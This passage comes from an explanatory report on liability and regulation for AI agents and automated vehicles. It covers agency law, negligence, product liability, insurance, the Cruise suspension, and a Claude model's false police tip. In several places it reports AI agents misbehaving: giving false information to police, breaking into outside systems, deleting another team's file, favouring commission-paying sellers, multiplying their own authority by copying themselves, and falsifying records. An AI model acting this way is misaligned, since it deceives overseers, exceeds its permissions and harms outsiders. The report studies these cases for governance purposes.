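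The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, the careless giving of false information, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent. Its rulings also do not bind other courts. But as in the coffee order, the outcome depended on what the outsider could reasonably believe. If the chatbot had promised a free flight to everyone who asked, a customer would have found it much harder to claim to have relied on that promise.

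The company that supplies the software can sometimes be the agent. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US federal court in 2024 let a claim proceed that a vendor of AI screening tools had acted as an agent of the employers using them. The court did not decide whether the claim was correct. Treating the vendor as the agent gives claimants someone to sue, since a vendor has legal personality and money.

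### Divided loyalty

An AI agent can follow all of its user's instructions and still serve someone else's interests. Desai and Riedl describe a user who asks for a record player costing less than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although an identical model is available for $300. It might have chosen the more expensive one because its training led it to favour sellers who oppose animal cruelty, or because its provider earns a commission from that seller. The purchase is within budget, so the user may never find out.

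Desai and Riedl cite an AI shopping service, Daydream, that already takes a 20% commission on the sales it generates. A human agent who accepted a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty and might have to hand over the money.

If the agent orders £210 of beans a week for each of the chain's twelve cafés when the same beans cost £200 elsewhere, the chain overpays by £6,240 a year. A 5% commission on these orders would earn the agent's provider £6,552. The chain would not detect this through its spending caps, because every order is small and the prices are normal.

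Providers can also build a conflict of interest into the agent's instructions. Desai and Riedl examine the rules that OpenAI published for its models in February 2025. These ranked the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the application, and then the user's. Under these rules, a shop's assistant could decline to discuss a competitor's products. In legal terms, the assistant would be the shop's agent. Its refusal is harmless if customers know this, but not if they think the assistant works for them.

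Current training aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) agrees, except for actions that would break the law. Kolt considers a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its choice benefited the user. But an explanation may be persuasive and false, so a test would be better evidence. A regulator could give an agent the same 1,000 shopping tasks twice, switching which seller pays a commission. If the agent's choices changed with the commission, the provider would have a conflict of interest to disclose or remove.

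### When agents appoint agents

According to Kolt, agency law normally lets a human agent appoint a *subagent* to help only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

AI agents can create copies of themselves, call on other companies' agents or hire people online. If software appoints a subagent, the software can't be held responsible for what the subagent does. The law would have to hold the nearest person or company in the chain responsible instead, and it may be hard to identify who that is if five firms' agents have contributed to one order.

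An agent can also multiply its authority by copying itself. The cafés' agent is allowed to spend £2,000 a day. If it creates four copies and each gets the same allowance, the five together can spend £10,000 a day. The purchasing system should count all five agents' orders towards a single cap, and no subagent should have a permission that its creator lacks.

Kolt also asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or to the human principal as well. Reporting to both is safer, because the creating agent might not pass on evidence of its own mistakes. But a principal who receives reports from 50 subagents will probably stop reading them, so someone would need to decide which events the subagents must report directly. Blycha and colleagues discuss conflicts between agents in the same organisation. Employees can ask a shared boss to settle a dispute, but for software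 agents someone must set the order of command beforehand.

### Should the machine be a legal person?

If the obstacle is that machines cannot be sued, legislators could remove it. Companies have no minds, but they are legal persons that can own property, make contracts and appear in court. Brensing (2026) argues in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that the law could give advanced AI systems a limited version of this status without deciding whether they are conscious.

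Brensing accepts that holding developers, operators and owners responsible works while they have real control, but argues that this responsibility becomes a formality as systems begin to learn and pursue goals by themselves, because the people held responsible did not make the decision. Brensing proposes that an AI system act through an operating company with a narrow purpose. A holding company controlled by people would own the operating company, bear ultimate liability and be able to reverse the arrangement. A pilot using limited companies in the EU is in development.

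The main objection is that a legal person can shield the people behind it. Suppose an operating company has £2,000 and owes £5,000 for coffee. Unless somebody else has to pay the rest, the supplier loses £3,000 while the people who profited from the agent keep their gains. Brensing reports that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki similarly warned that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility. Desai and Riedl see Air Canada's defence as a predictable early attempt to do so.

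Brensing answers the objection by making the holding company liable. But if the holding company always pays, the supplier could have claimed against it directly, and the machine's legal status adds little beyond separate accounts. If the holding company's liability is limited, the objection stands. Gervais and Nay conclude that agency rules achieve the aims of legal personhood by attributing an AI system's conduct to people, without giving the system any legal status.

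History also suggests that legal personhood alone is not enough. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace, but an AI agent may have no such officeholder.

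Legal personhood is most attractive for an "orphan" system, which keeps running after its owner has died or dissolved the company. If the system were a legal person, a victim could claim against any assets it held. But a compulsory deposit or insurance policy could also compensate victims, and somebody would still have to switch the system off. Requiring every agent to have a named, solvent person responsible for it would deal with both problems, provided that the agent's permissions expired once no such person remained.

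## Who pays when a delegated system causes harm?

Having a solvent company behind every agent helps a victim only if a legal rule makes that company pay. Most legal systems have three such rules. Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. Strict liability makes somebody pay whether or not anyone was careless.

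We can compare them using the city shuttle from the safety case. Its operational limits allow nothing worse than light rain, and its developer tested the rain sensor 3,000 times, always with the sensor clean. Suppose an operator runs ten of these shuttles, and one evening mud covers the rain sensor on one of them. The shuttle fails to detect heavy rain, drives on when it should stop, and hits a cyclist whom its cameras miss. Her care and lost earnings come to £400,000.

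### Negligence

To win in negligence, the cyclist must show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her injury. American courts sometimes judge what was reasonable by a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

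B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm.

Suppose cleaning the sensors every morning would cost the operator £20,000 a year and cut the fleet's annual chance of such a crash from 10% to 2%. Cleaning would then prevent 0.08 × £400,000 = £32,000 of expected harm a year, so an operator that skipped it would be negligent.

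The developer could have fitted self-cleaning sensors for £15,000 a year. If it could reasonably expect operators to clean the sensors by hand, only the 2% risk remained. Self-cleaning sensors would then have prevented at most £8,000 of harm a year, so leaving them out was not negligent. But if the developer knew that operators often skipped the cleaning, self-cleaning sensors might have prevented up to £40,000 of harm a year, and the developer should have fitted them.

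This calculation depends on uncertain estimates of the risk. If cleaning cut the risk from 5% to 1%, it would prevent only £16,000 of harm a year and cost more than it saved. It would take a long time to learn from experience which figures were right, because a fleet with a 10% annual risk has a 59% chance of going five years without such a crash, and a fleet with a 5% risk has a 77% chance.

The burden can also be impossible to state. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys software to detect patterns in scans that no doctor can see, so no amount of effort would let a doctor check its findings. A court may then infer from the injury that somebody must have been careless. Htin would have courts presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Texas already protects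 developers who follow such a standard. A court can check compliance with a standard more easily than reasonable care, but a developer could comply and still never test its system with a dirty sensor.

### Product liability

If the cyclist sues the manufacturer for a defect, she does not have to prove it was careless. In Europe, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so a shuttle that drives through a storm because of mud is probably defective.

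American courts distinguish manufacturing, design and warning defects. The sensor worked as its designers intended, so it had no manufacturing defect. To prove a design defect, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as a self-cleaning sensor, which reintroduces much of the Hand test. A warning claim would be simpler if the manual never told operators to clean the sensors.

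Product liability does not apply to an operator that neither made nor sold the shuttle. The manufacturer will argue that a properly maintained shuttle would have stopped, and the cyclist may have to sue both companies to find out which was responsible.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the cyclist has to prove only that the shuttle caused her injury. The law has traditionally reserved this rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

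Strict liability also gives the operator a reason to clean the sensors, because £20,000 of cleaning saves it £32,000 in expected claims. The two rules differ in who bears the £8,000 of expected harm a year that remains after cleaning. Injured cyclists bear that cost under negligence, because nobody was careless, while the operator bears it under strict liability and may therefore cancel trips on wet evenings when few people want to travel.

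However, strict liability can penalise the safer technology. Suppose human-driven minibuses on the same routes cause £12,000 of harm a year even when their drivers take reasonable care. Under negligence, their operator pays for none of it, whereas under strict liability the shuttle operator pays for the £8,000 of harm its vehicles cause. A city that compared only the operators' costs might keep the more dangerous vehicles. Applying strict liability to both would remove the distortion, and German law already makes the keeper of any motor vehicle liable without fault for injuries it causes.

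Htin objects that strict liability would burden innovation and could stifle open-source development, because developers would have to pay for misuse they could not foresee. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful.

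### Why autonomy makes proof harder

| Difficulty | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the behaviour | Can defeat the claim | Matters less, but may support a defence | Usually irrelevant |
| Nobody can explain the behaviour | Hard to show which precaution would have worked | Hard to show a defect, unless the court presumes one | Matters only if causation is in doubt |
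| Several companies contributed | The victim must prove each one's carelessness | The victim can sue the manufacturer, but not every company involved | Depends on whom the rule makes liable |

*An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) illustrates the problem of foresight with a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea. It sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and its designers may never have considered that people sleep there. But courts generally require a company to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. For example, a company can foresee that a shuttle might hit a cyclist in the rain, even if it doesn't foresee that mud will contribute to the collision.

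Harm is harder to foresee with general-purpose agents because they can cause so many kinds of it. The company behind a budgeting agent might not foresee that it would cancel a hospital appointment to avoid an overdraft. As researchers publish more failures, developers will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a harm. Gray Swan reported that an agent had deleted another team's file to free up space, so developers can hardly call that behaviour unforeseeable now.

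The cyclist needs the shuttle's logs to explain the crash, and the companies hold them. Her expert may find that the cameras recorded her clearly and the software did not respond to her, but be unable to say why. A claim for £400,000 may justify the expert's fees, but someone who loses £40 to a shopping agent will probably give up on recovering it.

Dividing damages among several companies is also difficult. Suppose a court awards the cyclist £400,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the operator, 40% to the developer and 10% to the sensor's supplier, but the operator is insolvent. If each company pays only its own share, she receives £200,000. Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the full £400,000 from the developer, which can then seek a contribution from the supplier. Srinivasan (2026) recommends that legislators choose a rule for harm caused by several developers' agents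 working together. One option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible. That would give victims an obvious company to sue, though the coordinating agent's only fault may have been relying on another agent's false report.

Contracts can shift the cost again. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how AI companies limit their liability, disclaim warranties and have customers agree to cover the companies' losses. The cyclist signed nothing, so a contract between the developer and the operator does not bind her. But if she sues only the operator, and the contract caps the developer's liability to the operator at £30,000, the developer avoids paying most of its £160,000 share and has less reason to improve the sensor. Tschider also criticises contracts that require consumers to supervise AI they cannot understand, and would move liability to the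 people "outside the loop" who design, train and test the system.

### Fault as a failure to educate

Smart and colleagues offer courts another way to identify fault. Developers cannot fully control how an autonomous system will behave, but they can control how thoroughly they test it and what they tell others about its limits. The same applies to *procurers*, who assemble a system for a particular use. Smart and colleagues describe four failures, each of which could occur with the shuttle:

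- **Syntactic failure.** The developer does not explain how the sensors can misread the world, for example that a muddy rain sensor gives the same reading as a dry one.
- **Semantic failure.** Somebody's intention is lost on the way into software. The city asks for a shuttle that stops in bad weather, and the developer programs it to stop for rain but not for fog.
- **Testing failure.** The developer omits a necessary test, such as a trial with a dirty sensor.
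- **Warning failure.** Nobody tells the operator to clean the sensor every morning.

The developer's own safety case recorded that the sensor was clean in every trial. That is good evidence that the developer failed to test the system properly, and also that it failed to warn the operator if it didn't disclose this gap in testing. If it did disclose the gap and the operator ignored it, most of the fault moves to the operator. A court can decide such questions from emails, manuals and test records, without understanding how the software processes images.

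The theory divides blame among companies better than it protects outsiders. No warning would have reached the cyclist, and if every company had tested and warned properly, she would receive no compensation for a rare failure. A developer might also warn of so many dangers that the important ones get lost. Smart and colleagues accept that strict liability may be preferable in some settings, and present their theory as an additional option.

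### The law in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 product liability rules. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that companies market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A shuttle that entered service in 2025 therefore remains under the old rules, even if it crashes in 2028.

The EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It also covers lost or corrupted data and removes the cap on damages, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes.

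A presumption for complex cases helps victims most. When technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it if the victim shows that it is likely. The cyclist, for example, would not have to explain why the cameras failed to detect her. The manufacturer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

The directive compensates only natural persons, so a company whose agent deletes its records has no claim under it. It also applies mainly to those who make and supply products, so an operator that leaves a sensor dirty is liable, if at all, under national negligence law.

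In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament have since pointed to gaps in the law, following reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had reached outside organisations during testing. The product liability directive may not cover such cases, because a model under test may not yet be on the market or in service. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act deals adequately with the risks of autonomous agents. However, fines under that Act do not compensate the organisations that agents have harmed.

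### The law in the United States

American victims mostly have to rely on negligence and state product liability law. Rossini's warning about gaps for model developers makes sense here because the developer may be several contracts away from the victim, and courts have few settled standards for how carefully it should test a model.

Liability for some wrongs also depends on intent. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if an agent breaks into a computer without anybody telling it to. Stanciuc also reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do what would be a crime for a person and leave nobody liable.

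Members of Congress have proposed two standards of liability for AI developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard similar to negligence. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would impose strict liability, making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

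Other lawyers consider the gap smaller. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that AI fits traditional liability law better than people tend to assume. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) endorses Gervais and Nay's argument that a system's autonomy should not by itself free companies from responsibility. That argument is persuasive as a principle, and California has made it law, but the victim must still prove what a particular company did wrong.

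### Britain's two Acts

Britain deals with compensation and offences in separate statutes. Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay anyone who suffers injury or property damage. An injured cyclist, for example, would not have to prove negligence or a defect. A court could reduce her award if she had been riding without lights, but the insurer could not rely on the policy's terms to avoid paying her.

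Once the insurer has paid the injured person, it can claim against any other company that would have been liable to her, such as the developer. It still has to prove that company's fault or a defect in the product, but it can afford better experts than she can. It will also notice if the same sensor fails in several accidents.

Owners keep some responsibility. If a crash happens because an owner failed to install an update that was obviously critical to safety, the insurance policy may exclude the owner's own injuries. The insurer must still pay other victims, but the policy may let it recover the money from the owner.

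The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the person in the car, called the user-in-charge, immunity from criminal liability for how the car drives while its self-driving feature is engaged. The user must still have insurance and make sure passengers wear seat belts. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out.

The authorised self-driving entity becomes responsible for the driving instead. Officials can order it to comply, fine it and make it provide redress, according to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information. The offence is more serious if the missing information would have revealed a danger that later killed or seriously injured somebody.

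*A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (Stamp, 2025) applies this scheme to the Tempe crash. Under such a law in Arizona, Uber would have had to disclose the flaws in its software before putting the car on the road. If it had concealed them, prosecutors could have charged it with the more serious offence over Herzberg's death. Stamp also argues that Vasquez would have been a user-in-charge and therefore immune.

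The Act protects users of a finished product much better than employees who test an unfinished one. It is doubtful that the immunity would have covered Vasquez, because Uber's test car needed Vasquez to watch the road. The car would probably have failed the Act's test for self-driving, and Vasquez would have kept a driver's ordinary duties.

### Extending the British model

Stamp would apply the same structure to other autonomous systems, possibly including robot-assisted surgery. An authorised company would be responsible while the system acted autonomously and the user would be responsible at other times, with a clear handover between them. Stamp accepts that the structure does not suit autonomous ships or weapons, which are subject to international law.

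The model works best when control passes at a definite moment. For example, a surgical robot's log can record that the surgeon took over at 10.42. But the café manager approves some of the purchasing agent's orders, ignores others and sets the budget for all of them, so control never passes completely between them.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a proposal from the European think tank Interface, ties liability to a five-level scale of AI autonomy. At the lowest levels, where an AI agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, liability stays largely with the user. Liability shifts towards developers as the agent gains more control over when and how it acts. At level 5, where the agent works with minimal human involvement, strict liability may be appropriate. Interface would group the companies that build the model and its supporting software together, so that a victim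 would not have to work out which one made the mistake.

If liability followed control, users could escape it by choosing the most autonomous agent available. Interface recognises this danger, and recognises that nobody authorises AI agents the way Britain will authorise self-driving cars. It would therefore still require users to choose and deploy agents with care.

The level of autonomy is an unreliable guide to who should pay. The café chain could have blocked its agent's £5,000 coffee order with a cap, however autonomous the agent was. If the agent falsifies its records to hide a mistake, the developer is better placed to find and correct the fault. Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's more direct principle that whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost should be liable.

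### A licence that reduces liability

The American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed in 2016 to link liability to voluntary certification. A new agency would test AI systems and certify those it found safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm, and a victim could collect the full amount from any company that developed, sold or operated the system. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence. If all the companies behind a certified system were insolvent, a fund run by the agency would pay.

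If the shuttle were uncertified, the cyclist could collect her £400,000 from the developer alone. If the agency had certified it on condition that operators cleaned the sensors daily, she would have a strong negligence claim against an operator who hadn't done so. But if the operator had met every condition, she might get nothing, even if the agency had overlooked the danger that harmed her.

Scherer's scheme avoids banning products that officials do not yet understand, but certification appeals most to companies with substantial assets to lose. If strict liability would cost a large developer £500,000 a year more than negligence, certification is worth up to that amount a year to the developer. A company with few assets may expect to pay little under either rule, so it has less reason to apply. If it does not apply, the people its systems harm cannot claim from the fund, which covers only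 certified systems.

### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a start-up with £2 million in assets sells dosing software to 100 hospitals. Each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update will injure many patients at once and cause £50 million of harm. More thorough testing would cost £100,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%.

The testing would prevent 0.008 × £50 million = £400,000 of expected harm a year, four times its cost. But the start-up cannot lose more than its £2 million. Under strict liability, the testing would save it only

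0.008 × £2 million = £16,000

a year, so it does better financially by skipping the tests. Testing would pay for itself only if the company had at least £12.5 million to lose. Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive, because a careful company escapes liability altogether, but the company would still need £10 million. If the accident happens, the patients share £2 million and recover 4% of their losses.

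### Compulsory insurance

A legislator could require the start-up to carry £50 million of insurance. If the insurer charged the expected loss plus 20%, the premium would be £600,000 a year without the extra testing and £120,000 with it. The start-up would save £480,000 in premiums by spending £100,000 on the testing, and the insurer would pay the patients in full. Interface proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which an insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

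This works only if the insurer can tell whether the start-up does the tests. If it charges every company the same premium, it gives none of them a reason to be careful. Insurers also have no claims history from which to calculate a premium for a new kind of agent.

Failures that happen together are even harder to insure. If 1,000 unrelated companies each have a 1% chance of an accident in a given year, the insurer can expect about ten claims and set money aside for them. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and fail together, the insurer may receive no claims for decades and then 1,000 in one week. It would have to limit its cover or exclude such an event, which would leave the largest losses uninsured.

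### Punitive damages

Weil has proposed punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, for risks too large to insure. A company would owe them when it caused a modest harm through a failure that could have caused a catastrophe. The company would pay for the catastrophic risk at that point because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe.

Suppose that one kind of failure usually causes £1 million of harm, but causes £100 billion one time in 1,000. The expected catastrophic harm is about £100 million per failure. A court would therefore award roughly £100 million on top of the £1 million in each ordinary case, giving developers a strong reason to prevent the failure.

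The extra payment depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the payment should be £10 million instead. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that such damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Weil's approach would require changing both rules. It also depends on a smaller accident happening first, and a start-up with £2 million could not pay the extra sum.

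### Could liability govern delegation alone?

The Trump administration relies heavily on lawsuits to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that creators are "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. One advantage of liability is that a developer usually knows its system better than any official does and can choose the cheapest effective precaution. Lawyers can also act when legislators do not. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general".

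But liability fails to deter a company that cannot pay, as with the start-up. It also fails when victims do not sue. If a shopping agent favours sellers that pay its developer a commission, it might cost each of 100,000 customers £6 a year. Together they would lose £600,000 a year, but most would never notice, and none would have much reason to hire a lawyer. A class action would help only after somebody had discovered the favouritism.

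Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of lawsuits gives developers of the most advanced AI a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks. The shuttle's developer faces this problem on a smaller scale. If it tests dirty sensors and they fail, the cyclist's lawyer can use its report as evidence, whereas without the test the developer can say it did not know about the problem. A court may find that failing to test was negligent, but only after somebody has been hurt and has identified the missing test.

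Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power, before harm occurs, to make sure that developers investigate risks properly. For the shuttle, a regulator could require the developer to test dirty sensors and submit the results as a condition of the licence, so that the developer could no longer protect itself by not investigating the risk.

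## How can regulators supervise a system after it is deployed?

Tests with dirty sensors, required as a licence condition, show how the shuttle behaves on the day it is tested. A year later, the developer may have rewritten the software, the city may have moved a bus stop, and the operator may have begun running the shuttle after dark. Regulators therefore also need in-use supervision, which means monitoring, incident reporting, investigation and sanctions after deployment.

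### Records and incident reports

Investigators can reconstruct a machine's decision only if the machine stored the relevant data. Many cars carry an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. An automated car also needs a log of when the system was driving and when it asked a person to take over, because who is liable can depend on both.

Someone has to decide which events trigger the recorder. In a May 2026 paper on heavy vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, associations of carmakers and parts suppliers consider sudden braking an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for a vehicle that has to store data for several months. Recording only detected collisions takes less storage, but it leaves out near misses that might have warned of a fault.

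A reporting rule has to state which events count and how quickly the company must report them. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and in 2023 they had one day to report a serious crash after learning of it. Draft UN guidance from spring 2026 includes reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". SAE proposed adding that a performance problem is an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one. Regulators would then not receive a report about every slightly worn sensor, but a company can't estimate how often a problem will occur when it has happened only once.

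The number of near misses an operator reports can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose one operator reports 40 near misses in a million miles and another reports five over the same distance. The second fleet may be safer, or its software may detect only the worst cases. If the regulator penalises the higher figure, companies will learn to look less closely. The regulator would do better to check a random sample of raw recordings from both fleets and count the near misses each operator overlooked.

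### Investigation without blame

People are more likely to explain a mistake if the explanation won't be used to punish them. In American aviation, pilots can report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

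Accident investigators similarly keep their work separate from decisions about liability. US law bars claimants from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the board can look for causes without deciding who pays. After the Tempe crash, it could examine Uber's safety culture as well as the driver's conduct. Britain's planned inspectors for automated vehicles will work the same way.

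This arrangement still allows punishment, since police and regulators can gather their own evidence. An engineer who admits to missing a test helps prevent the next accident. But the arrangement shouldn't protect companies that hide what happened, because withholding evidence such as a video makes another accident more likely.

### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

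Engineers who later reviewed the crash for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, but very dangerous when somebody is under the car.

Cruise met officials from California's DMV the next day. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered in some meetings with officials, and that staff had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

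On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless trips across the country two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report. Together, these payments equalled less than seven hours of its losses, which had exceeded $700 million in the quarter before the suspension. For a company spending that much to enter a market, losing permission to operate is a far stronger threat than fines of this size.

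But 22 days passed between the crash and the suspension, and the rest of the fleet had the same flaw throughout. The delay arose partly because officials depended on Cruise to show them the evidence. If a rule had required the company to automatically send the complete recording of any serious crash, there would have been no argument about the video, and the DMV's engineers could have noticed the dragging within a day or two.

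### Suspending part of a permission and restoring it

A regulator can suspend part of a system's authority and leave the rest in place. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver, which gave the company a way to show that it had fixed the fault. Its 2026 ban on Waymo covered only freeways. A regulator can act sooner if it can impose a narrow restriction, because a mistake then disrupts passengers less.

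Before restoring a system's authority, the regulator should know what caused the failure and have evidence that the repair works. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles with nobody aboard before one dragged a pedestrian, so another million clean miles would be weak evidence that the repair works. Testers could instead place a dummy under a car on a closed track and repeat the collision from different angles. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without the car dragging the dummy would put the failure rate in those conditions at no more than 1%. The regulator could then return the cars to the road in stages, as it would for a first approval.

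Cruise never completed this process in California. It resumed some driving with people aboard in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Suspending a general-purpose agent can do harm. A driverless taxi can park when it is suspended, but an agent may have ordered only half the parts for a repair or cancelled a hospital appointment without booking a new one. The suspension order would have to state who takes over unfinished tasks.

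### Approving changes in advance

Any software repair creates a version that nobody has approved. The UN's experts on automated driving have not yet decided how to handle this. In May 2026, their working group listed "system updates and thresholds" as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The FDA has one answer. Under a law passed in 2022, it can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI describes three parts:

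- **The changes.** The manufacturer lists specific changes that it expects to make, and the device must keep its approved use.
- **The protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version and tell users about it.
- **The impact assessment.** It sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose a company sells software that finds 90% of cases of diabetic eye disease. The company's plan might let it retrain the software for a second type of camera, provided that each new version still finds at least 88% of cases in images that were not used to train it. The company would need to submit a new application to use the software to detect glaucoma.

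The plan should compare every version with the one the FDA approved. If it instead allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce detection from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. The company should also have to report failed attempts and use fresh test images, because repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing, a company that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰).

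A similar plan could work for routine fixes to a driverless car. General-purpose agents are much harder to cover, because retraining a model to write better code may also change how it handles a payment, and no developer can list every task that an update might affect. A deployer that gives an agent a narrower job can still use the method. The café chain's policy, for example, requires new tests after a change of model.

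### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The case became public on 9 October in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described several kinds of unintended action on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

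Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The police website marked the model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

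Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them.

A duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened only the last nine days, because the clock starts when the company learns of the event. Most of the delay came before that. A duty to search the logs would have made more difference, provided that the search recognised the tip as a problem:

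| Duty on the developer | Latest date for telling the police |
|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 7 October |
| Report within one day of discovery | 29 September |
| Search logs every week, then report within one day | 26 July |
| Automatic alert for any form sent to the police, then report within one day | 19 July |

Many reporting rules would not have covered the tip, because it injured nobody and the model was doing internal work for its developer. To cover such cases, a rule would have to apply whenever an agent acts on an outsider's system, whether or not the developer has released the agent. It would also have to list some acts that companies must report even when no harm results, such as giving false information to the police. Without such a list, each company decides for itself which incidents are too minor to report.

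Public reports also help other companies find problems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three incidents. A person who spent ten minutes reading each run would need about 13 working years to finish such a review, so companies would need software to do most of the reading to meet any duty to search logs.

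Incident registers can spread such warnings more widely. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which has an entry on those three cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But public monitors can only list incidents that someone has disclosed.

After the tip, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. In effect, Anthropic investigated itself, suspended part of its own system's authority and will decide when to restore it, whereas in the Cruise case the DMV decided to suspend.

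### Cheating that spreads between agents

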